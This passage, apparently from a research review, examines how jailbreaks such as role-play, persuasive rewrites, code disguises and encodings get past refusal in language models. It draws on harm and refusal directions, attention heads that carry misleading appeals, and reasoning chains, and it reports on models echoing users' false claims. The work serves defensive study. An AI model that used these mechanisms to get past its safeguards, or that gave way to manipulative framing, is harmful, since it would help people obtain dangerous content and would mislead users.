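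The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the same difference measured at the end of the template. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does.

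This casts doubt on the earlier result. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky mainly measured "perceived harm" close to where Zhao and colleagues find refusal, so the fall they saw may largely have been a fall in refusal. The weaker drops across all tokens fit this interpretation. Repeating their measurements at the last token of the instruction would test it more directly.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. Adding the refusal direction has the same effect, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions represent different things. To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues used a test they call reply inversion. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. To classify a request as harmful, the model therefore had to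 give an answer that sounds like agreement instead of refusal.

| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as baking a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The results for the harmfulness direction are hard to explain as a general push towards refusing, because the same change that makes the model decline a plain request makes it say "Certainly" here. Both results would follow if the change affected how the model classifies the request.

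The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding it doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, since the model still answers "No" about the cake. But "No" is also a typical word of refusal, so the direction could produce it regardless of that judgement. For the harmful request, adding the direction changes a correct "Certainly" into a false "No". Either the model now judges the request harmless, which seems unlikely, or the direction has just produced a negative word.

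In an online discussion of the work, a reader similarly asked whether a "No" in this test counts as a refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may bring out words of refusal without any deeper decision to decline. They also expected mixed results if the question did not dictate the two possible answers, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining to reply. A useful further test would ask whether the request is safe, so that "No" would mean it is harmful. This could show whether the refusal direction changes the model's classification or just its choice of word.

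### Persuasive prompts that leave the harm signal high

Zhao and colleagues then examined jailbreaks, including adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewrites and prompt templates. They gave each prompt a harm score, based on whether its hidden states at the end of the instruction were closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They also gave it a refusal score, based on whether its hidden states at the end of the chat template were closer to those of refused or accepted requests. Refusal scores were low overall, but some jailbreaks still had high harm scores.

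Latent Guard is a detector built from the harm score. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe prompts, correctly classified only 17.8%. Most of these prompts still looked like harmful requests in Qwen2's hidden states, even though Qwen2 had answered them.

This is the most direct evidence on persuasion so far, and it counts against the idea that persuasive rewrites usually work by making a request look harmless to the model. They may still work that way in the remaining quarter of cases. The contrast with Llama Guard is less informative about causes, because Llama Guard is a separate model with different training. Its low score may mean that many of the rewrites looked innocuous, or that its training data included little persuasive text.

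The 75% also doesn't show how much of the harm signal remains, because a detector of this kind only determines which side of a boundary a prompt falls on. Suppose a plain request scores 0.8, a persuasive version scores 0.1, and anything above zero counts as harmful. The detector flags both, although the persuasive version has lost most of its harm signal. A detector might also flag a persuasive prompt because of its style, such as an insistent tone, rather than the request inside it. Testing harmless requests in the same persuasive wording would show how often that happens.

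### Role-play and matched requests

Chowdhury and colleagues ran this kind of control for role-play. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both into the same four role-play prompts. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged across the four prompts.

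Their measure compares the pairs with and without role-play. Let $r$ be the average hidden state for the plain harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts, and let $\delta$ be the same difference under role-play. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests is as strong as before along the original direction, and a score of 0 means no difference remains along it. For example, if $r$ is (4, 0) and $\delta$ is (3, 2), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" when measured over the words of the request and "refusal transfer" when measured over the template tokens that introduce the reply.

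When role-play overturned a refusal, retention was 0.75 to 0.80 in the late layers of three models, but transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the request, but much of that distinction was gone by the start of the reply. Transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, when a model still refused despite the role-play. A model can evidently refuse even when the signal is less than a third as strong as it is for a plain request.

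High retention is limited evidence that the model still treats a request as harmful under role-play. The harmful and harmless versions contain different words, which remain in the prompt under role-play, so the hidden states over those words would differ even in a model that did not represent harm. Retention shows only that role-play leaves the distinction between the two versions available to the model.

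The main comparison also has a confound. On Llama and Qwen, the plain requests included a short system message describing a helpful assistant, but the role-play prompts did not. Gemma's template has no place for a system message, so neither condition had one. Gemma's scores were still almost the same, with retention of 0.80 and transfer of 0.11 where refusal was overturned, so the system message is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

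To test whether the weakened signal mattered, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the difference, $r - \delta$, back into the template tokens. At some settings, the models again refused every harmful request. They also removed the direction $r$ from plain requests, which eliminated up to 96.8% of the refusals. These tests were exploratory because the researchers used the same requests to compute the direction and to measure its effect.

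Later tests used separate requests and changed the template tokens to cancel the average effect of one part of the prompt. When the prompt had closing instructions but no persona, cancelling the scenario's effect raised refusal of harmful requests by 59.2 percentage points on Llama and 74.6 on Gemma. Such edits also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The edit seems to have made the models, or at least Gemma, more likely to refuse in general, so these results do not show that it reconnected refusal to a judgement of harm.

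### Why one part of a prompt depends on the rest

Chowdhury and colleagues tested eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions, and no part had the same effect in every combination. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Once both were present, adding a persona raised it by another 12.4 points.

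The scenario and the closing instructions each did more when the other was present. If $C$ is the rate of harmful compliance, this means that

$$(C_{\text{both}} - C_{\text{instructions}}) - (C_{\text{scenario}} - C_{\text{neither}}) > 0$$

If the two parts only added their effects, the expression would be zero. Persuasion could explain an interaction like this, because a premise can make little difference to an argument until another premise connects it to the conclusion. A mechanical account could explain it equally well, with two weak influences together pushing the model past a threshold.

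Finding out what the components behind a jailbreak respond to could help choose between these explanations. In Llama 3.1, replacing the output of three attention heads in one layer with their output from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Inserting their output from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads carry part of the scenario's effect.

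Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish between acting out a scenario and analysing it, a difference in meaning. When they copied the heads' output from prompts that asked the model to carry out the activity into prompts that asked for analysis, harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But swapping the heads' output between differently worded requests for analysis also changed compliance, which shouldn't happen if the heads respond only to meaning. They may respond to both meaning and wording, but we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributes.

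### Attacks that change the harm reading

Not every jailbreak leaves the harm signal in place. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal directions in three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1, at the positions Zhao and colleagues identified. They also measured harm and refusal over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from harmful, harmless and refusing replies.

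| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | High | Low | Both strong |
| Readable prompts reworded by a model | Low | High | Both strong |
| Requests disguised as computer code | Low | Low | Both moderate |

The role-play result agrees with those of Chowdhury and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. The reworded prompts show the reverse pattern, and they are closer to what people usually mean by persuasion, since a model revises them until they work. They lowered the harm signal below zero, as the strong form of the persuasion explanation predicts. Strangely, the refusal signal stayed active even though the jailbroken model complied.

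Style could explain some of the fall in the harm signal. Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from 300 AdvBench requests, which are mostly short commands, and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. A long, polite, reworded request may resemble the UltraChat prompts whatever it asks for. Matched pairs like those of Chowdhury and colleagues would remove much of this difference in style. The rewording may also have made the request itself milder, in which case a lower harm signal would be correct.

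The table describes layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are almost perpendicular. Around layer 12 they are much more similar, so measurements there could not separate harm from refusal as cleanly. If those middle layers largely determine the model's response, the separation at layer 27 shows how the model stores the two signals afterwards and may reveal little about how the response was determined.

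These results conflict with Zhao and colleagues' less than they first appear to. Zhao and colleagues claim only that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal high, and their detector missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts. The measurements also differed, since they counted how many prompts fell on the harmful side of a boundary in Qwen2, while Chua and colleagues compared how far each kind of attack moved Llama 3.1's hidden states along a direction. Persuasive rewrites from a list of techniques may also differ from prompts that a model revised after each failure in how much they disguise the request.

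Differences between the models could also explain part of the disagreement. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models from 75 pretraining runs and recorded how often each jailbreak prompt got past refusal. Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, which differed only in their random seed. If chance differences in pretraining can change which jailbreaks work, two models from different companies may well process the same jailbreak differently.

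Kwon found a similar division in an exploratory comparison of many kinds of attack. Role-play and changes of tense left the harm signal in place. The signal collapsed under encodings that the model could not decode, since a model cannot register harm in text it cannot read. The result for tense is more surprising, because it suggests that a past-tense request can still register as harmful even though the model treats it as a question about history.

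Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together on harmful prompts and harmful replies. Attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. This fits with the idea that the models had been registering harm without acting on it, as they seem to under role-play. But the training also included examples of explicit refusals and raised the harm signal itself on the reworded prompts, so the improvement doesn't show that a broken link between harm and refusal originally caused every jailbreak.

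The harm signal during the reply is further evidence that the model detects dangerous content while writing it, even when it had not registered the request as harmful. Similarly, a person who believed a false story about a request might notice the danger only when writing out the answer.

### Goals, framing and stated intent

A prompt can keep its goal and still change how the model weighs that goal. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, borrow this idea from research on framing in people. In a standard example, a treatment with "90% survival" sounds better than one with "10% mortality", although the facts are the same. They apply it to jailbreaks with a simple model of the decision to comply:

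$$\Pi = \omega(F)^{\mathsf T}(r_T - b_T)$$

Here $r_T$ lists the rewards of carrying out the task, $b_T$ lists the penalties, and $\omega(F)$ gives the weight that the framing $F$ puts on each consideration. The language model complies if the weighted total $\Pi$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose helpfulness has a net value of 4, harm has a net value of −6, and the threshold is zero. If each has a weight of 0.5, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a new framing changes the weights to 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harm, the total is 1 and the model complies, even though the value of harm is still −6.

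To separate goal from framing, Farzam and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that do the reverse. They trained a small network to split a language model's hidden states into two parts, one similar across prompts with the same goal and the other similar across prompts with the same framing. Goal and framing were concentrated at different layers, and the framing part helped detect jailbreaks across several families of models. These results show that a model represents framing in a form researchers can extract, but they do not show that framing works by changing weights, which is an assumption of the decision model.

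Goal and framing are not always separable, either. Farzam and colleagues deliberately let them overlap somewhat, because many combinations of goal and framing would make no sense as a prompt. Sometimes a reader also needs the surrounding text to identify the goal. For example, someone who asks how to get into a locked phone could be its owner or a thief, and a reader can't tell which from the request alone.

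Kwon tested this with 24 requests that had both legitimate and harmful uses. Each request came in three versions, with no stated purpose, a harmless purpose or a harmful one. In one about a locked phone, the user had either forgotten the passcode to their own phone or wanted to read a former partner's messages. A small Qwen model refused 33% of the requests with a harmless purpose, 62% of those with no stated purpose and 71% of those with a harmful purpose.

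These rates correspond to 8, 15 and 17 refusals out of only 24 requests. The difference between the harmful purpose and no stated purpose is two requests, which could easily be chance. The gap between the harmless and harmful purposes is larger. The model refused more often when the purpose was harmful, which is desirable because a model that ignored stated intent would either refuse the phone's owner or help the thief.

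A lie about intent can exploit this same sensitivity. If the thief claims to own the phone and the model believes it, the model reads the request differently, for a reason that would be good if it were true. This would be persuasion in the strong sense. The model can be deceived this way, as a locksmith might be, without any fault in how it processes the prompt.

### What the harm signal can show about persuasion

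A high harm signal rules out the version of the strong persuasion explanation in which the prompt makes the model regard the request as harmless. Three studies suggest that this version is wrong, or at least incomplete, for role-play. The evidence on persuasive rewrites is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' detector still flagged most of them, but Chua and colleagues' reworded prompts lost their harm signal.

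People often go along with a request without being persuaded that it is right, so a high harm signal in a jailbroken model is compatible with the weak form of the social explanation. It is also compatible with the mechanical explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, with no prompt to persuade them, the models' behaviour changed but their harm signals barely did.

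Under Farzam and colleagues' decision model, a prompt could also make the language model give less weight to harm without changing how harmful the request seems. This could count as persuasion even if the harm signal stayed constant.

Asking the model two questions could help separate these cases. An experimenter could take matched prompts like those of Meincke and colleagues and, in place of the final instruction to answer, ask either whether answering the request could cause harm, as in reply inversion, or whether an assistant ought to answer it anyway.

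| Could answering cause harm? | Ought an assistant to answer? | Most natural interpretation if the original prompt gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The prompt changed the model's view of the danger |
| Yes | Yes | The prompt made the harm seem justified |
| Yes | No | Mere compliance or a mechanical failure of refusal |

The persuasive prompt should be compared with its control, since the model may consider a borderline request acceptable even without persuasion. The cue might also directly influence the answers to these questions. A model that defers to a famous scientist when deciding whether to help might defer again when asked whether helping is right. Reading the harmfulness direction alongside the answers would partly check for this.

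A change in the harm signal can come from deception, a true and relevant fact, a milder request or a style that resembles harmless text. The model takes account of a reason only in the first two cases, and in the second it is doing what its developers want. Researchers can test whether the model is responding to a reason by keeping the style constant and varying whether the added information is relevant to the danger. If an irrelevant sentence in the same style lowers the signal just as much, the model probably isn't responding to the reason.

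### Is the harm signal a belief?

Zhao and colleagues describe the harm signal as the model's "internal belief". They use the word more narrowly than usual, to mean that the model's hidden state for a request is closer to those of refused harmful requests than to those of answered harmless ones. A belief in the ordinary sense responds to evidence, guides several kinds of behaviour, and holds steady when the same thing is said in different words.

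The harm signal has some of these features. Changing it affects two kinds of behaviour, whether a model refuses and how it answers a question about harm. A separate experiment by Kwon suggests that the signal also responds to more than alarming words. Kwon trained a classifier on hidden states to score harm from 0 to 1, then compared harmful and harmless requests with and without such words.

| Request | Refused | Average harm score |
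|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.04 |

Removing the alarming words from harmful requests made no difference. Kwon read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, close to where Zhao and colleagues find refusal, so the classifier could have been measuring refusal instead of harm. The third row is evidence against this, because the model refused those harmless requests 59% of the time, and a classifier measuring refusal should have scored them much higher than 0.23.

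The same classifier was much less reliable on new data. Harmful requests from AdvBench, which it was trained on, scored 0.97 on average, but unsafe requests from another collection averaged only 0.49. When Kwon trained it on more varied harmful requests, the second collection's average rose to 0.89, but false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words rose from 12% to 64%. What the classifier measures therefore depends partly on the wording of requests in a particular dataset.

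Another possible problem is that researchers read the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, and collections of harmful and harmless prompts may end differently, for instance with a full stop or a question mark. A signal that changed with the final punctuation would be unlikely to represent the model's belief about the request, so studies that use the direction should give all their prompts the same ending.

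Even a reliable signal might represent a dangerous subject rather than a judgement that answering would do harm. A historian and a criminal can ask about the same poison, and a model could represent the subject equally strongly in both cases while judging the requests differently. If the harmfulness direction represents the subject, the signal should stay high under a jailbreak that mentions it, whether or not the prompt has persuaded the model that answering is safe.

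Kwon's 24 requests could help test whether Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction tracks the consequences of answering or mostly the subject of the request, because they keep the subject the same and change the stated purpose. Kwon found a direction that separates harmless purposes from harmful ones, but computed it at the last token of the prompt, where it may partly reflect the difference in refusals. Measuring Zhao and colleagues' direction at the end of the instruction, with the same final words in every version, would be more informative. A reading that was lower for the phone's owner and higher for the former partner would suggest that the direction tracks consequences, while one that stayed the same would suggest that it mostly tracks the subject.

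## Tracing persuasion inside models that answer factual questions

In jailbreak experiments, it is hard to separate persuasion from other causes of failed refusal. Factual questions avoid part of this problem. Suppose a user argues that the man swallowed by a whale in the Bible was Noah, when the expected answer is Jonah. The experimenter knows both the right answer and the wrong one the user is arguing for. The question is harmless, so gaps in refusal training cannot explain why the model changes its answer. If the model has to reply with a single letter, nobody needs to grade how harmful or complete the reply is.

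### A dataset of misleading arguments

The whale question comes from a dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Earth is Flat because…*. They collected 1,500 easy questions, put them in multiple-choice form, and had GPT-4 write a plain false statement for each. For the whale question, the statement was that Noah was swallowed. GPT-4 then wrote three kinds of appeal to support each false statement. Logical appeals offered facts and evidence, usually invented, such as fossil evidence in the whale example. Credibility appeals relied on the speaker's credentials, and the one for the whale question comes from someone who claims to have spent a lifetime studying the Bible's original languages. Emotional appeals tried to stir the reader's feelings.

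Xu and colleagues tested five models in conversations of up to four turns. Each conversation began with a false statement with no supporting argument, and the user then either repeated it or argued for it. The initial statement overturned between 4.1% and 63.4% of correct answers. By the fourth turn, the share of correct answers overturned had reached 20.7% for GPT-4 and 78.2% for Llama 2. Logical appeals worked best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and credibility appeals worked best in the other five.

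This suggests that arguments persuade more than bare assertion, but the arguments were also longer than the statement they replaced. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) checked the effect of length in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, where a model rewrote short claims using persuasion techniques to fool automated fact-checkers. The rewrites added an average of only 1.44 tokens to claims of about 17 tokens. The techniques that added the most text were not the most effective. Red herrings added about 10 tokens and rarely fooled a fact-checker that had the evidence, while vague wording, the most damaging technique, slightly shortened the claims. Length alone therefore doesn't explain those results, but the difference in length between a paragraph of argument and a one-line statement is much larger.

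### From the appeal to the answer

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used part of this dataset to trace how an appeal changes a model's answer. They tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 489 questions, with nine appeals for each question. They instructed each model to put accuracy above agreeing with the user. The user either argued for a wrong answer or expressed no preference, and in both cases listed four options.

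On questions that Llama 3 answered correctly without an appeal, 46.7% of the appeals led it to a wrong answer. Nearly all of these wrong answers were the one the appeal supported, and across the four models the share was 86% to 98%. If the appeals had merely confused the models, each of the three wrong options should have made up about a third of the errors.

Sun and colleagues found that attention heads in earlier layers pick up key words from the appeal and change a feature that marks one of the options as favoured. A few heads in the middle layers then attend to the marked option and copy it into the answer.

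They worked backwards from the answer by activation patching, replacing the output of one component $c$ during a successful appeal with its output from the prompt without the appeal. The component's score is the average gain in the probability of the correct answer:

$$R(c) = \text{mean}\left[p_{\text{correct}}(\text{patched}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuaded})\right]$$

One of Llama 3's 1,024 attention heads, in layer 17, restored 47.3 percentage points, while the next best restored 12.0. Sun and colleagues call such heads decision heads. They found one in each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and two in Qwen3.

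A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it takes from each place. One can write it as

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention that the head gives to token $j$ and $v_j$ is what it would pass on from that token. An appeal could change either. To separate them, Sun and colleagues restored only the attention weights and left the $v_j$ as they were under the appeal. The table shows how many points of correct-answer probability each method regained.

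| Model | Whole head output restored | Attention alone restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 (stronger of two heads) | 36.1 | 28.2 |

Attention alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the whole head's effect in Llama 3, and about three-quarters or more in the other models. At this stage, the appeal works mainly by changing which option the head attends to.

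The head's outputs fall into four clusters, one for each option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. The tokens of each option already carry this code, so the head does little more than copy it. When an appeal succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option the user argued for, and when it fails, the output stays where it was. The jump may look cleaner than it usually is, because Sun and colleagues left out examples where two options had nearly equal probabilities.

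What, then, determines where the head attends? Sun and colleagues found that one number per option gives a good approximation. The score that sets the attention to option $j$ is roughly

$$s_j \approx k\,(u \cdot h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state at the end of the option, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $k$ is a positive number shared by all the options. Suppose that $k$ is 1 and that the projection onto $u$ is 2 for the correct option and 1 for the wrong one. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the correct option gets about 2.7 times as much. If an appeal raises the wrong option's projection to 3, the ratio reverses, and the head mostly copies the wrong option.

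To test whether this feature controls the choice, Sun and colleagues removed it from every token and then added it back to one option at eight times its usual standard deviation. They did this for each option in turn, so an unaffected model would have chosen the boosted option 25% of the time. Llama 3 chose it 56% of the time and Qwen3 90%, while random directions left the rate at about 25%. The feature clearly influences the answer, but it is not the whole explanation, because Llama 3 still chose another option 44% of the time despite such a large boost.

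Finally, Sun and colleagues examined how the appeal changes the feature. They made versions of the appeals that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a generic phrase, such as "a person" for "Christopher Columbus", and kept only those that restored the model's correct answer. They then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads at the answer options from the run with the original appeal into the run with the generic one. On Llama 3, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by 60 percentage points, or 72% of the difference between the two prompts. On Gemma 3, it reproduced only 12% of the difference, although copying in the opposite direction reproduced 63%. Holding the decision heads' attention fixed while changing earlier layers suppressed much of the effect on the answer, as expected if the influence passes through those heads.

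The earlier heads gave names about six times as much attention as the names' share of the text would predict. But more than half of the attention these heads gave to the appeal went to other words, so "key words" is a slightly narrow description of what they pick up.

### Removing the name of the answer

A model might choose an option just because the appeal mentions it. Someone who skims a passage about Columbus and then sees his name in a list could choose him without weighing any argument. The generic versions cannot show how often this happens, because Sun and colleagues selected them for failing to persuade.

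In a separate, more informative test, Sun and colleagues had a larger model replace each name with a description that still identified the answer, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. They kept every edited appeal, whether or not it worked. The table gives the share of appeals that led to any wrong answer and, in brackets, the share that led to the wrong answer the appeal supported.

| Model | Original appeal | Name replaced by a description |
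|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 46.7% (42.5%) | 33.6% (30.7%) |
| Gemma 3 | 34.0% (30.2%) | 21.5% (16.6%) |
| OLMo 2 | 63.4% (54.6%) | 39.2% (29.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 53.9% (53.0%) | 26.7% (21.0%) |

The appeals lost between 28% and 50% of their success when they no longer named an option, so naming an option accounts for a substantial part of their effect, but not all of it. The same decision heads remained the most important in every model, and restoring their attention among the options again recovered much of the probability of the correct answer.

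To link "the Father of History" to Herodotus, a model has to use its knowledge that they are the same person, because matching strings of letters is not enough. To that extent, the mechanism responds to the meaning of the appeal, which no one has shown for an adversarial suffix. The edits may also have weakened the appeals in other ways. On Qwen3, wrong answers that the appeal did not support rose from about 1% to 6%, which suggests that some of the descriptions were confusing.

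The test does not show that the argument matters, because a description still draws attention to the answer. A good control would be a passage of similar length that describes Herodotus without recommending him, or one that argues against him. If those passages moved the decision heads just as much, the models would be responding to the mention of Herodotus rather than the argument for him. The authority prompts that Meincke and colleagues used on jailbreaks would also be improved by describing the famous scientist without giving the name, which would show how much of the effect depends on the name.

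### The same heads respond to good evidence

Sun and colleagues tested whether the decision heads are a weak spot that misleading text exploits. They used a set of questions called BBQ, each of which has an ambiguous version and a longer one. The ambiguous version describes two people and gives no basis for choosing between them, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. The longer version adds information that settles the question, so changing the answer is correct.

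For each model, they selected 500 pairs in which it answered both versions correctly, and copied each head's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one. Copying the output of Llama 3's decision head had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads, switching the answer to the one the evidence supported in 44.6% of pairs. Gemma 3's decision head also ranked first, at 47.4%, and OLMo 2's ranked second, at 40.4%. Qwen3's two heads ranked first and third, but copying them individually switched only 6.0% and 1.4% of the answers.

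Sun and colleagues also tested a task that involved hardly any argument. A model had to choose the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page contained an added instruction to choose it. The same head in Llama 3 was again the most important.

| What changed Llama 3's answer | Effect of copying the decision head's output |
|---|---|
| A misleading argument | 47.3 points back towards the correct answer |
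| Relevant new evidence | 41.0 points towards the answer the evidence supports |
| A command hidden in a web page | 32.2 points back towards the original choice |

The sizes are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and the way of calculating probabilities differ. But an argument, a piece of evidence and a command all affect the answer partly through the same head, so we can't tell whether an influence was legitimate just because it passed through that head. If the model distinguishes good reasons from bad ones, it must do so mostly in the earlier layers that set the feature, or in other components.

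In this circuit, then, attention is the means of persuasion rather than an alternative to it, as the levels explanation allows. It is still uncertain how far "persuasion" is the right higher-level description, because the path carries names and commands as well as arguments.

The shared pathway also complicates attempts to protect models, because a decision head that ignored all context would resist valid corrections as well as lies. Sun and colleagues trained a small adjustment to the decision heads that made them less sensitive to appeals. On new questions, it raised Llama 3's accuracy under persuasion from 53.7% to 75.1%, and the model kept 95% of its answers to prompts without an appeal. An adjustment trained on two kinds of appeal also helped against the third. A sensible next test would be whether an adjusted model still changes its answers on BBQ. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan,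 Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests both sides of this trade-off by measuring how models respond to valid corrections and to misleading arguments.

### Choosing an option and being convinced

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the models were persuaded. Picking option C is behaviour, like the essays Kelman's schoolchildren wrote, and a model might pick C to go along with the user while still "holding" that the answer is B.

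Xu and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a question. After each turn, they asked the question separately instead of relying on the model's reply to the user, and they kept the question and answer out of the conversation's record. In roughly a quarter to a half of the conversations, depending on the question set, ChatGPT at some point agreed with the user's false claim but gave the right answer when asked separately. This is close to what Kelman would call compliance, and it shows that agreement in a reply is poor evidence that the model's answer has changed.

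Even so, the separate question comes while the persuasive text is still in the prompt. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes a check that repeats the question without the persuasive context. Taken literally, this would give the model the same input as before the conversation, so its answer could differ only by chance. But GPT-4o mini gives changed answers on the check in the published examples, so some trace of the conversation presumably remained in the input.

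Sun and colleagues did not separate agreement from belief even to this degree. Their prompt asks for the answer right after the appeal, which ends with the user expressing confidence that the model will agree. The instruction to put accuracy first makes politeness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The generic appeals had the same ending and the models still answered correctly, so social pressure alone was not enough in those cases.

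They trained simple classifiers on the inputs to the decision heads, using only prompts where the appeal had succeeded. On new questions, the classifiers told the correct option from the one the user supported 81% to 90% of the time. The user had recommended the wrong option in every one of these prompts, so a classifier that detected the recommendation would do just as well as one that detected the truth. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model still recognises the truth after being persuaded, which would be comparable to the harm signal that persists in some jailbroken models. Adding prompts in which the user argues for the correct answer would show whether the classifiers detect the truth or the recommendation.

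*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) offers a stricter standard, treating a belief as central to the extent that other beliefs depend on it. Someone who stops believing that the Earth is round should also have to change their beliefs about navigation and time zones. In one of the paper's examples, a DeepSeek model resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepted it after the user made the exchange a matter of personal trust. If the model still explained time zones in the usual way afterward, that would suggest it had gone along with the user without believing anything new.

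The same standard could be applied to the circuit. After an appeal for Noah, an experimenter could ask an open question, without answer options, that depends on who was swallowed. If the appeal had only made the model pick the recommended letter, the model should answer as it did before the appeal. If its answer changed, the appeal would have affected more than the choice of an option. Restoring the decision head's attention during the open question would then show whether this wider change also passes through the head.

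*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) offers some evidence about whether the reasons in an argument matter. It measured attention in Qwen2.5 as the model began to respond to another model's argument. In the final layer, each token of the argument's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention on average, and each token of the supporting explanation received 0.03%. This suggests that the model used the conclusion but not the reasons, which would count against the strong form of the persuasion explanation. But this is a single case study, and earlier layers could have moved information from the explanation into the conclusion's tokens. A better test would be to replace a sound explanation with an irrelevant one while keeping the conclusion the same.

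### From answers to refusals

Nobody appears to have tested whether the decision heads affect refusal. Sun and colleagues studied multiple-choice tasks in fairly small open models, and none of their prompts was a jailbreak. The patching results also come from selected examples. On Llama 3, 277 of 1,179 prompt pairs met the conditions, which included that all four models answered correctly without the appeal and that the answer clearly switched to the wrong one with it.

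The decision heads cannot work in quite the same way when a model refuses a request, because they attend to the ends of listed options and an ordinary request has no such list. The earlier part of the pathway might apply more readily to refusals, since a model has to pick up information from an appeal whether it then complies or refuses.

Studies of refusal have also found important heads, but they searched for different things. Yin and colleagues found early heads that control refusal in the same version of Llama 3. They classified heads only in layers 0 to 12, so their search excluded the decision head in layer 17. Sun and colleagues searched layers 0 to 16 for the heads that pick up key words, and comparing the two teams' lists would be an easy first test. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and reports that switching off about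 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. It selected those heads for their effect on refusal, so it is still unclear whether persuasive text acts through them.

Epifantsev and colleagues provide the closest link between the two tasks. They found that, in Llama 3.1, the heads that produce the answer letter also slightly suppress refusal of hazardous multiple-choice questions. An experimenter could connect the tasks more directly by having the model choose between two listed options, answering a request or declining it, after a persuasive prompt or its matched control. If the decision heads carried the cue's effect on that choice, the experimenter could then patch those heads, and the earlier heads that feed them, while the model writes an ordinary reply. Tan and colleagues have already used the same persuasion test on factual and safety questions, but they measured only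 the models' behaviour. Running their questions on an open model would let researchers compare the heads involved in each.

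## What models write in their reasoning before complying

Many recent models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they reply. This text seems to show how they reached a decision, and it can be read without the special tools needed to measure attention heads and harm signals. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first words, but a reasoning model can decide at any point in these steps. If a persuasive prompt works by giving a reasoning model a reason to comply, that reason may appear in the chain of thought.

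### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output (distillation). The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

Each of the four models received 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. It wrote five chains of thought for each request and five replies for each chain, and a grader scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the decision to comply depends on the chain, scores should vary less among replies that follow the same chain than among all replies to the same request. They varied substantially less on all four models. On GPT-OSS, the average standard deviation among replies to the same chain was 0.003,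 so the finished reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

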